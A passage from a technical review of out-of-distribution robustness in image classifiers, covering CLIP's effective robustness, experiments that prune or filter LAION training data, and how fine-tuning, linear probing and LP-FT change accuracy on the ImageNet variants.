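*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing test sets may already contain groups of images on which accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, but that averaging hides them. Suppose a model's ID accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, and we test it on 1,000 out-of-distribution images. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 75% on 600 of them and falls from 40% to 30% on the other 400. Overall accuracy rises from 46% to 57%, so the model appears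 to follow the usual trend even though it got worse on two fifths of the images.

Their method, OODSelect, searches for such images. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers trained thousands of models and looked for OOD examples that the models with the highest ID accuracy got wrong. They separated out the examples that models misclassified most often, to avoid mistaking images that are simply hard for evidence of spurious correlations. Across widely used benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues found subsets, sometimes making up more than half of the OOD test set, on which higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy.

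These results call for some caution because the method selects images by how models answer them. As with ImageNet-A, this can produce a pattern that a random sample would not show. With enough images and a flexible search, some subset will show a falling trend by chance. The researchers report that their subsets are semantically coherent, which chance would not easily produce. If an image type can be named in advance, such as one kind of building in one region, a fresh sample of it would test the trend directly.

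Despite this criticism, the overall line still holds for average accuracy, and a developer who wants to maximize that average can use it. But a model with zero or positive effective robustness may be getting steadily worse on an important group of images, much as a good average on FMoW-WILDS can hide poor results in Africa.

### Models trained on different data

Effective robustness compares models with the same accuracy on the ordinary test, so it depends on which test counts as ordinary. ImageNet's validation images are in-distribution (ID) for a network trained on ImageNet, but they are just another test set for CLIP, which scores higher on several ImageNet variants than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that pretraining blurs the distinction between ID and out-of-distribution data, but they still call the task's own data ID.

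Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, propose using several ID test sets that together cover the training data of all the models, so that the baseline depends on more than one score. Suppose two models both score 70% on ImageNet, but one, trained on web images, scores 75% on held-out web images and the other scores 50%. A baseline that uses only ImageNet predicts the same OOD accuracy for both. With both scores, the baseline can predict higher OOD accuracy for the web-trained model, so less of that model's OOD accuracy counts as effective robustness.

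In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, SigLIP2 and EfficientNetV2 had nearly the same overall accuracy, but SigLIP2 was about six points more accurate on renditions. By the usual definition, those six points are extra effective robustness. But the two models trained on different data, so the gap could reflect better generalisation or simply more drawings in SigLIP2's training data.

Some researchers avoid fitting a line. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compare 326 models, dividing each model's OOD accuracy by its ordinary ImageNet accuracy and combining the ratios from five datasets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The ratio is easy to calculate and needs no set of baseline models, but it does not fully correct for ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, AlexNet keeps 78% of its accuracy and ResNet-152 keeps 86%, although both lie close to the same probit line.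 Hesse and colleagues also found that adversarial training raised the combined ratio, as it does the ratio on ImageNet-R alone, but significantly reduced ImageNet accuracy.

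## Whether web-scale pretraining makes these tests in-distribution

Before 2021, most gains on the ImageNet variants came from better ordinary accuracy. Even models trained on hundreds of millions of extra images gained at most about two points of effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. CLIP was the first model to depart clearly from that pattern. Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, used zero-shot, with a ResNet-101 that had the same ImageNet accuracy. The scores are in percent.

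| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.2 | 74.5 |

The line fitted by Recht and colleagues predicts that an ordinary model with 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet will have 64.4% on ImageNet-V2. ResNet-101 is almost exactly on that line, and CLIP is 5.7 points above it.

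The larger differences between CLIP and ResNet-101 need more careful interpretation. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same network, was almost bound to do badly. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, so CLIP's 88.9% does not mean it recognises renditions better than photographs. The ImageNet-Sketch result is the easiest to interpret, because the test has all 1,000 classes and its images were not selected using a model. CLIP got more than twice as many sketches right as ResNet-101.

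Many researchers took these results to mean that CLIP generalises out of distribution. Whether they are right depends on what caused the gains, and on whether CLIP had already seen sketches and renditions among the web images it was trained on.

### OpenAI's explanation

In its announcement of CLIP, OpenAI compares a model trained on ImageNet to a student who studies for an exam using only past papers. Zero-shot CLIP never trains on ImageNet's labelled images, so it can't "cheat" in this way, and its ImageNet score should be closer to its accuracy on other pictures.

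OpenAI tested the idea by training a linear classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points, but average accuracy on seven other datasets that measure robustness did not improve. So some of what a classifier learns from ImageNet's training set is useful only on ImageNet. The experiment does not show why CLIP's features were good for sketches.

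The same announcement says that CLIP generalises poorly to images its training data did not cover. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, zero-shot CLIP scored 88%, while people score 99.75%. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images like MNIST's. They concluded that CLIP mostly avoids the problem of generalisation by relying on the hope that training on enough varied data will make every test "effectively in-distribution".

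### Captions, training loss or data

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, considered five possible causes of its robustness:

- the size of the training set
- the kinds of images in it
- the captions used in training
- the text descriptions used to classify
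- the contrastive loss, which moves matching pairs closer together and mismatched pairs apart

Training set size was already an unlikely cause, because earlier experiments had shown that models trained on random subsets of a dataset lose accuracy but stay on the same line. Fang and colleagues tested the other four possible causes.

To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many of ImageNet's training images came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. The text contained the class name for 94% of these images. They then trained the same type of network on these images in two ways, as a CLIP model with the captions and as an ordinary classifier with the labels.

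At a given ImageNet accuracy, models trained with captions were about as accurate under shift as those trained without them, and neither kind came close to OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Fang and colleagues also tried starting from OpenAI's text network, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This made the models more accurate but did not increase their effective robustness.

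These models were weak, so the experiment alone would not rule out a benefit from captions at a larger scale. A second experiment kept the images from a web dataset, YFCC-15M, and discarded nearly all the language. YFCC-15M has 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions, and CLIP models trained on it are more robust than ImageNet models.

Fang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on these images without any text, using SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names. If exactly one class appeared, they used it as the image's label. They fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on the resulting 1.7 million labelled images.

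| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then ordinary classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The second model is slightly less accurate on both measures, and its effective robustness is similar to CLIP's. This also limits OpenAI's explanation, because the model's last stage was ordinary supervised training on ImageNet's list of classes, yet it was still more robust than models trained on ImageNet. If training for the benchmark harms robustness, the cause seems to be ImageNet's images more than its classes.

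The text descriptions CLIP uses to classify images made no real difference either. Fang and colleagues tested more than a hundred variations, including some that surrounded the class name with random words. A few raised effective robustness, but only by making CLIP much less accurate. Replacing some of CLIP's answers with random guesses would have the same effect.

Finally, Fang and colleagues tested networks that others had trained on ImageNet's images with contrastive methods, including SimCLR and SwAV, and found little or no effective robustness. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the kinds of images it trains on. Captions help indirectly, because they let developers use a very varied collection without paying anyone to label it.

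That conclusion is well supported, but it can mean two different things. A network trained on varied photographs might learn what objects look like well enough to recognise them in a style it has never encountered. Or the web might contain many sketches and paintings, in which case ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are not out of distribution for CLIP.

### Removing the images most similar to the tests

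The simplest way these tests could be in-distribution for CLIP is if it trained on copies of the test images. Radford and colleagues looked for near-duplicates between CLIP's training data and 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and it rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. However, a training set with no copies of the test drawings can still contain thousands of similar ones, such as other drawings of violins.

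Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) went further in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* and removed images that were merely similar to the test images. They used LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates left 199 million images and barely affected the accuracy of models trained on the data.

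They measured the similarity of two images as the cosine of the angle between their features from a trained CLIP model. By this measure, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are closer to LAION-400M than to ImageNet's training set. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. By contrast, 0.14% of ImageNet's own validation images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, and 2.67% have them in ImageNet's training set.

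CLIP is also more accurate on test images that resemble its training images. It correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest training image was quite different (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% of those with a duplicate in the training data. The difference could have another cause, since common objects may be both easier to recognise and more frequent on the web. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP after deleting 50, 100 or 150 million training images. Accuracy on the test fell much faster when they deleted the images most similar to the test images than when they deleted images at random.

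Deleting that many images also removes many that aren't close matches, so the main experiment was more selective. For each test image, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. After this, no test image had a closer match in the LAION data than in ImageNet's training set. If close matches were the reason for CLIP's advantage over ImageNet models, the advantage should have disappeared.

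CLIP models trained on the reduced datasets lost some accuracy on some of the tests but stayed far more accurate than the hypothesis predicted. One of these datasets, pruned against six test sets at once, including all four ImageNet variants, still had 187 million images. The researchers concluded that close matches could not explain CLIP's performance and that some other property of the data must be responsible.

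### Training on photographs alone

A year later, largely the same team tested a more basic possibility, that CLIP needs to train on renditions of some kind, whether or not they resemble the test images. They call the presence of any renditions in the training data "domain contamination", as opposed to the presence of particular test images.

To test it, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed a web-scale dataset without renditions. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then used 13,000 to train classifiers and the rest to tune and test them. They set the classifiers strictly enough that about 98% of the images accepted as natural, or as renditions, really were.

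The cautious classifiers selected two datasets from the 199 million images: LAION-Natural, with about 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million renditions. They left out the other 64%. Even 16 million renditions is more than a thousand times the number in ImageNet's training set.

The team then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size. One was a random sample of LAION. For two more, the team replaced some of the photographs with renditions, 13 million in one set and 16 million in the other. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five photographic test sets and on seven rendition test sets, which include ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. The last column uses versions of the rendition test sets from which the team had removed stray photographs.

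| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9 | 22.0 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 | 39.6 |

When trained on LAION-Natural, which contains no renditions, CLIP lost nearly half its accuracy on the original rendition tests and more than half on the cleaned ones. Its accuracy on photographs hardly changed, so LAION-Natural was not simply a worse dataset. The comparison with the mixed sets is the most convincing because the only change was to swap some photographs for renditions.

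The photographs-only model still had some ability to generalise, since its accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance. Its accuracy without any exposure to renditions may be a little lower, because a classifier with 98% precision could have left around a million images in the training set that were not clearly photographs. A model trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions in later training to reach the same accuracy on renditions.

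At equal ImageNet accuracy, CLIP trained only on photographs had much lower effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R than CLIP trained on ordinary web data. The two were about equal on the photographic tests, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. CLIP's advantage on these three tests therefore does not depend on renditions and must come from something about the web's photographs. Their variety is the obvious candidate, though this experiment did not test it.

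The models were small by current standards, and OpenAI's CLIP trained on seven times as many images. In the experiments, the relative loss stayed about the same as the dataset grew from 4 million to 57 million images. There was no sign that adding photographs would teach a model to recognise drawings, though a much larger number might.

### How the two experiments fit together

The first experiment seems to show that training images similar to the tests matter little, and the second that they matter a great deal, because the two experiments removed different images. If a test set contains a sketch of a violin, the 2023 method would delete a web sketch of a similar violin, but it would probably keep a sketch of a lighthouse or a cartoon of a cow if no test image closely resembled it. A model trained on the remaining images could still learn how artists draw objects with lines.

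Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this in 2024 by running their new classifiers on the pruned dataset from 2023. Even at the cautious setting, at least 6.4% of its images were renditions, compared with 7.9% before pruning. Their number fell from roughly 16 million to 12 million, so pruning had left about three quarters of the clearly identifiable renditions in place.

The results are therefore compatible. CLIP can recognise a drawing without having trained on a similar one, so it is generalising and not just memorising, but it does this well only if it has trained on drawings of some sort. Sketches are new examples of a familiar style for CLIP, while the style itself is nearly new to an ImageNet model. A score on ImageNet-Sketch therefore measures a different ability in each case, and it also becomes harder to choose an ordinary test to compare it with.

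Fang and colleagues' conclusion that training data determines robustness also holds. More specifically, the renditions in that data matter most for robustness on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

### Shifts that the web does not already cover

If the web contains most styles of picture, a test for web-trained models needs images that are rare there. In *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues argue that older tests of artificial distortion no longer work because blur and JPEG compression are common in web images. They designed six new distortions that should be absent from web data. Many current models found the new test hard, including multimodal ones such as GPT-4o, but the best models matched or beat the best human participants. So at least some models can cope with distortions they have probably never encountered, although success on synthetic distortions may not predict success on new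 styles or new countries.

Training on web data does not always make the older distortions easy. Huang and colleagues found in 2026 that a smaller version of CLIP still loses far more accuracy on the standard artificial corruptions than on the four ImageNet variants. CLIP's training data must have included many blurred and compressed pictures, so having some examples of a distortion is evidently not enough to make a model robust to it. The examples may be too few or too mild, or the captions may not name the object that the blur obscures.

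Another approach is to look for misleading cues in photographs from the web. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024), by Wang, Lin and colleagues, introduces CounterAnimal, a set of photographs showing each animal on a common background and on a less common one where a CLIP model did much worse. Polar bears, for example, appear on snow and on grass. Other CLIP models, with different networks and training data, also lost accuracy on the less common backgrounds, while models trained on ImageNet lost less.

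The test's backgrounds were chosen using a CLIP model's errors, which puts CLIP models at the same disadvantage here as ResNets on ImageNet-A. The results therefore don't show that ImageNet models are generally more robust to backgrounds. The weakness is still real, since CLIP models that played no part in the selection share it. Models therefore learn different shortcuts from different kinds of training data, and a test built around ImageNet's shortcuts will miss some of CLIP's. Wang, Lin and colleagues also found that larger models and models trained on cleaner data lost less accuracy.

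### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use small CLIP models to compare methods, so a recent paper can contain scores well below those of 2021. The first two columns of figures below come from Huang and colleagues' 2026 study of ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models. The second gives the best result on each test from more than 20 techniques that adjust the model during use. The last column repeats the scores of the best CLIP model from 2021. All figures are accuracies in percent.

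| Test | Small CLIP | Small CLIP, best technique for each test | Best CLIP of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 71.1 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9 | 64.0 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 | 52.1 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 79.3 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9 | 58.4 | 77.2 |

Switching to the larger model helps more than the best technique does on every test. The larger model improves most over the unadjusted small CLIP on ImageNet-A, by 29 points, while the best technique adds 10.5 points there. The larger model also takes larger images, which should help with ImageNet-A's many small objects. Taesiri and colleagues measured 71.3% for a CLIP network of the same design that takes smaller images, so image size probably accounts for only part of the gain.

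Newer image encoders score higher still. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot accuracies of about 80% on ImageNet-V2 and 93% on ImageNet-A for the largest of Meta's models. The ImageNet-A figure is above the 90% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. ImageNet-A was built to be nearly impossible for a ResNet-50, but it no longer distinguishes much between the strongest models.

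ImageNet-R is close to the same point. CLIP scored 88.9% in 2021, which left 11 points for improvement, and wrong labels probably account for at least 1.5 of them. Some of the remaining errors will be cases such as plush toys, where the official label is debatable.

Models have more room to improve on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch. On V2, however, a higher score mostly reflects higher ordinary accuracy, and a perfect score is out of reach because so many images have more than one valid label. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch still vary widely between models, although roughly 6% or more of its labels may be wrong. Part of the difference between two models' Sketch scores may come from how many drawings each trained on, which outsiders can't check when a developer keeps the training data private.

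## What fine-tuning does to accuracy under shift

Zero-shot CLIP does well on the ImageNet variants, but developers who need a model for a particular task usually fine-tune it. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of fine-tuning on ImageNet itself. They trained all the weights of the small CLIP model ViT-B/16 further on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The scores are in percent.

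| Test | Zero-shot | After fine-tuning | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | +13.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | +9.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | −1.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | −12.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | −13.1 |

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the same figures for this model: after fine-tuning, 70.6% on ImageNet-V2, 45.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 36.6% on ImageNet-A.

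Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs lowered its accuracy on cartoons, which it had been able to classify before. This decline is more surprising than a lack of improvement would have been.

### Why ImageNet-V2 and the other variants disagree

Judged by accuracy on ImageNet-V2, fine-tuning helped. Judged by effective robustness, the accuracy above what ordinary models with the same ImageNet score reach, it did not. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted predicts an ImageNet-V2 accuracy of 1.11 × 68.3 − 20.2 = 55.6% before fine-tuning and 1.11 × 81.3 − 20.2 = 70.0% after it. CLIP's effective robustness was therefore

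61.9 − 55.6 = 6.3 points before, and 70.9 − 70.0 = 0.9 points after.

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy by 13.0 points on ImageNet but only 9.0 on ImageNet-V2, where an ordinary model with the same ImageNet gain would improve by about 14.4. With Chopra and colleagues' figures, CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-V2 over ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy falls from 6.2 points to 0.6. The margin of error on ImageNet-V2 is about 0.9 points, so the remaining advantage could be due to chance.

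Fine-tuning teaches a model details specific to ImageNet, such as how to tell its many dog breeds apart and which object in a crowded photograph the label usually refers to. Most of this also helps on ImageNet-V2, because Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's data collection procedure. It helps much less with recognizing a cartoon or embroidered dog. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP gains more accuracy from learning the task than it loses by forgetting what it knew before, but on the other three variants it loses more than it gains.

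Effective robustness falls in both cases. On the three variants where accuracy falls, effective robustness falls by more than accuracy does, because the model's higher ImageNet score raises the accuracy expected of it on those variants.

An average over the variants hides this difference. Wortsman and colleagues report that CLIP's average accuracy on five shifted tests, the four above and ObjectNet, fell from 58.1% to 53.8%, but the individual results include a nine-point gain and a thirteen-point loss.

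Whether average accuracy rises or falls after fine-tuning can depend on which tests are included. For ViT-B/32, a CLIP model that divides images into larger patches, Chopra and colleagues average ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. This average rose from 55.6% to 56.0% with fine-tuning, although accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 68.8% to 60.9%. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, which they report separately, fell from 32.7% to 22.5%. If ImageNet-A were included, the average would fall from 49.9% to 47.6%.

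### Training only the final layer

Some of the loss occurs even when the image network does not change. Radford and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features. It raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by 5.8 points but lowered it by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

Wortsman and colleagues repeated this experiment and also fine-tuned the whole network, so their results show how much each step costs.

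| Test | Zero-shot | New final layer only | All weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |

Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy on ImageNet by one point compared with training only the final layer, but lowered it by 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and 10.7 on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-Sketch, training only the final layer had already caused most of the loss. A likely reason is that the new layer learns from photographs which features to rely on, and it may give a lot of weight to colour, which black-and-white sketches lack.

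Freezing the features and training only the final layer does not always prevent a large drop in accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues did this, accuracy on YTBB-Robust, a test made from video frames, fell from 95.8% to 66.5%.

### How effective robustness fades during training

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tested models after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The main models were large ResNets that Google had pretrained on its collection of 300 million images. As these models trained on ImageNet, their accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 kept rising, but their effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 peaked and then disappeared. Networks that started from random weights never had much effective robustness.

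The fine-tuned model had no effective robustness left on ImageNet-V2 but still had some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

Andreassen and colleagues also found that every standard model in their comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's validation images. The best of their effectively robust models classified 237 of these correctly, about a tenth, spread across 198 classes. Partway through fine-tuning, pretrained models thus make different errors from standard models, but by the end of training their predictions are much more similar.

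Forgetting what was learned in pretraining does not seem to fully explain the loss of effective robustness. When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training kept that accuracy at 63% but did not increase the model's effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, a new collection of CIFAR-10-style pictures. A model can evidently stay accurate on its old task without applying what it learned there to the new one.

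### Feature distortion in a two-layer model

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) derives a more specific explanation from a very simple network. A matrix B turns an input x into features Bx, and a final layer v turns the features into a prediction vᵀBx. Pretraining supplies B, but the final layer is new, so v starts at zero or random values.

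Linear probing changes only v. Fine-tuning changes v and B together to reduce the squared error. If a training example has the true value y, the model's error is r = y − vᵀBx, and a training step of size η adds

2η r v xᵀ

to the matrix B. The size of this change depends on the error r. An untrained final layer makes large errors, so training changes the features a lot while the final layer is still learning.

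The change also contains the factor xᵀ, so it affects only directions that the training data span. If a new input u is at right angles to every training input, then xᵀu = 0 and its features Bu never change. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs like the training data but not those of very different inputs. The final layer adapts to the changed features, so it no longer suits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

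For example, suppose each input has two numbers, the true rule is y = 20x₁ + 20x₂, and pretraining has already found an ideal feature, 3x₁ + 3x₂. The only training input is (1, 0), for which y is 20. Linear probing sets v, the weight on that feature, to 20/3, which gives the right answer for every input.

Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and also changes b, the feature's weight on x₁, which starts at 3. The step in v is proportional to rb, and the step in b is proportional to rv. With very small steps, v² and b² grow by the same amount, so b² − v² stays at 9. The error reaches zero when vb = 20, which happens at b = 5 and v = 4.

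The feature is now 5x₁ + 3x₂. The prediction for the training input (1, 0) is 4 × 5 = 20, which is correct. But the prediction for the new input (0, 1) is 4 × 3 = 12, when the right answer is still 20. Stopping early would not help, because this prediction is always 3v and v never goes above 4.

If training had instead started from the linear-probing solution, v = 20/3, the error would already have been zero and the feature would not have changed. This suggests a remedy that Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT, which trains the final layer first and then fine-tunes the whole network.

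"Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proves that fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on out-of-distribution data at every stage of training when the pretrained features are good enough and the test data include directions missing from training. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on in-distribution data because it can adjust them. The proofs cover only linear networks, and the one for LP-FT (linear probing followed by fine-tuning) also assumes perfect features, in which case linear probing alone would be enough. The case for LP-FT in real networks therefore depends on experiments.

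### Linear probing and fine-tuning on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten shifts, using CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50s pretrained in various ways for the rest. In Entity-30 and Living-17, the test images show kinds of a class that were not in the training images, such as polar bears when the training bears were black bears and sloth bears. FMoW here uses the same satellite collection as FMoW-WILDS but holds out whole regions instead of years. The figures are OOD accuracies in percent.

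| Training data | Test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL, similar classes from another source | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Entity-30 | New kinds of each class | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Living-17 | New kinds of each class | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 |
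| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Fine-tuning was more accurate on in-distribution data, averaging 85.1% against 82.9%, but less accurate on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which were designed to replicate the original test sets. This fits the theory, since a replicated test set contains little that the training data do not cover.

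The DomainNet result deserves less weight than its size suggests. Fine-tuning scored 4.9 points below linear probing there even on ID data, perhaps because the training set had only about 20,000 images. Without DomainNet, linear probing's average lead on OOD data shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0.

On the satellite images, fine-tuning raised accuracy in North America from 49.1% to 56.5% but lowered it in Africa and Europe from 36.6% to 32.0%. The 32.0% score varied between runs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.5 points either way, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

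LP-FT was the most direct test of the theory, because it changes the starting point of fine-tuning and little else. It averaged 85.7% on ID data and 68.9% on OOD data, better than either method alone. On ImageNet, LP-FT and ordinary fine-tuning both reached 81.7% with the same amount of computation, but LP-FT averaged about 60.6% on the four variants, compared with 48.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the satellite images from Africa and Europe, LP-FT scored 36.8%, no better than linear probing.

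Measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved farther, as the theory predicts, but only slightly, and in the theory's extreme case the OOD features would not move at all. With LP-FT, both distances were roughly 20 times smaller. So the evidence that a trained final layer protects the features is stronger than the evidence that the damage comes from a mismatch between ID and OOD features.

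Kumar and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning had gone on too long. They chose the stopping point and learning rate (the size of the training steps) that gave the best OOD accuracy, which nobody could do in practice without OOD labels. Fine-tuning's average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3%, still below the 67.1% that linear probing reached under the same rule.

### How much the final layer explains

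An untrained final layer cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy. The fine-tuning run described at the start of this section used CLIP's zero-shot classifier, whose final layer comes from text descriptions and already works well before fine-tuning, but accuracy fell on three of the four variants.

Both studies used CLIP ViT-B/16 and reached almost the same ImageNet accuracy, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the starting layer matters.

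| Model | ImageNet | Average of the four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.4 |
| Fine-tuned from an untrained final layer | 81.7 | 48.1 |
| Fine-tuned from the zero-shot layer | 81.3 | 54.9 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 60.6 |

Starting from the zero-shot layer appears to avoid more than half of the loss, but the two studies used different training settings, so the starting layer may not account for all of the difference. The remaining loss is compatible with feature distortion. Larger initial errors lead to larger changes in the features, and the zero-shot layer initially gets about 32% of ImageNet wrong, compared with about 20% for a linear-probed layer.

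Andreassen and colleagues found less benefit from a good starting layer. When they fine-tuned ImageNet models on CIFAR-10, keeping the pretrained final layer and matching each CIFAR-10 class to ImageNet classes made no significant difference to effective robustness at the end of training. However, the shifted test set, CIFAR-10.1, is very similar to CIFAR-10, so the theory predicts little damage from distortion there.

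Accuracy under shift also depends heavily on the learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for ten passes over the training data at two learning rates that differed by a factor of ten. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but accuracy under shift differed by up to 8 points. A developer who compared only ImageNet scores could miss this difference. The before-and-after table shows results for one reasonable way of fine-tuning CLIP, and other settings can lose much more or much less accuracy under shift.

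Another possible cause is how far the weights move from their pretrained values. Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet in eight ways and tested the models on other datasets. Methods that moved the weights further tended to have lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.82. But several of the eight used adversarial training, which often lowers accuracy for other reasons. Distance alone is a poor explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original size and lost only 2.1 points on average, while one adversarial method moved them by 13% and lost 14.1.

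### ImageNet-RIB

The fine-tuning data in these experiments are usually ImageNet or another large set of ordinary photographs, but many developers have only a small, specialised dataset. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduced ImageNet-RIB, the Robustness Inheritance Benchmark, to study this case. The benchmark uses the ImageNet variants, which are usually test sets, as training data.

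The benchmark has eight datasets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and three sets of artificially altered ImageNet pictures. Researchers fine-tune a model on one of them and test it on the other seven. If A_pre(j) is the model's accuracy on dataset j before fine-tuning and A_i(j) its accuracy after fine-tuning on dataset i, the score for i is

RI(i) = (1/7) Σ [A_i(j) − A_pre(j)],

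where the sum runs over the seven datasets other than i. This is relative robustness averaged over seven tests. The final score is the average over all eight choices of i.

The table gives results for ViT-B/16 networks that differ in their pretraining. The starting accuracy is the average over the eight datasets, in percent, and the changes are in points.

| Pretraining data | Starting accuracy | Change after fine-tuning | Change after linear probing | Change after LP-FT |
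|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with strong augmentation | 41.8 | +1.3 | +0.7 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-21K, a larger ImageNet collection | 48.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| ImageNet-21K, with strong augmentation | 56.6 | −5.5 | −0.3 | −2.6 |
| OpenAI's 400 million web images | 60.6 | −38.0 | −2.0 | −36.9 |
| LAION-2B, about 2 billion web images | 60.4 | −38.1 | −2.0 | −37.1 |

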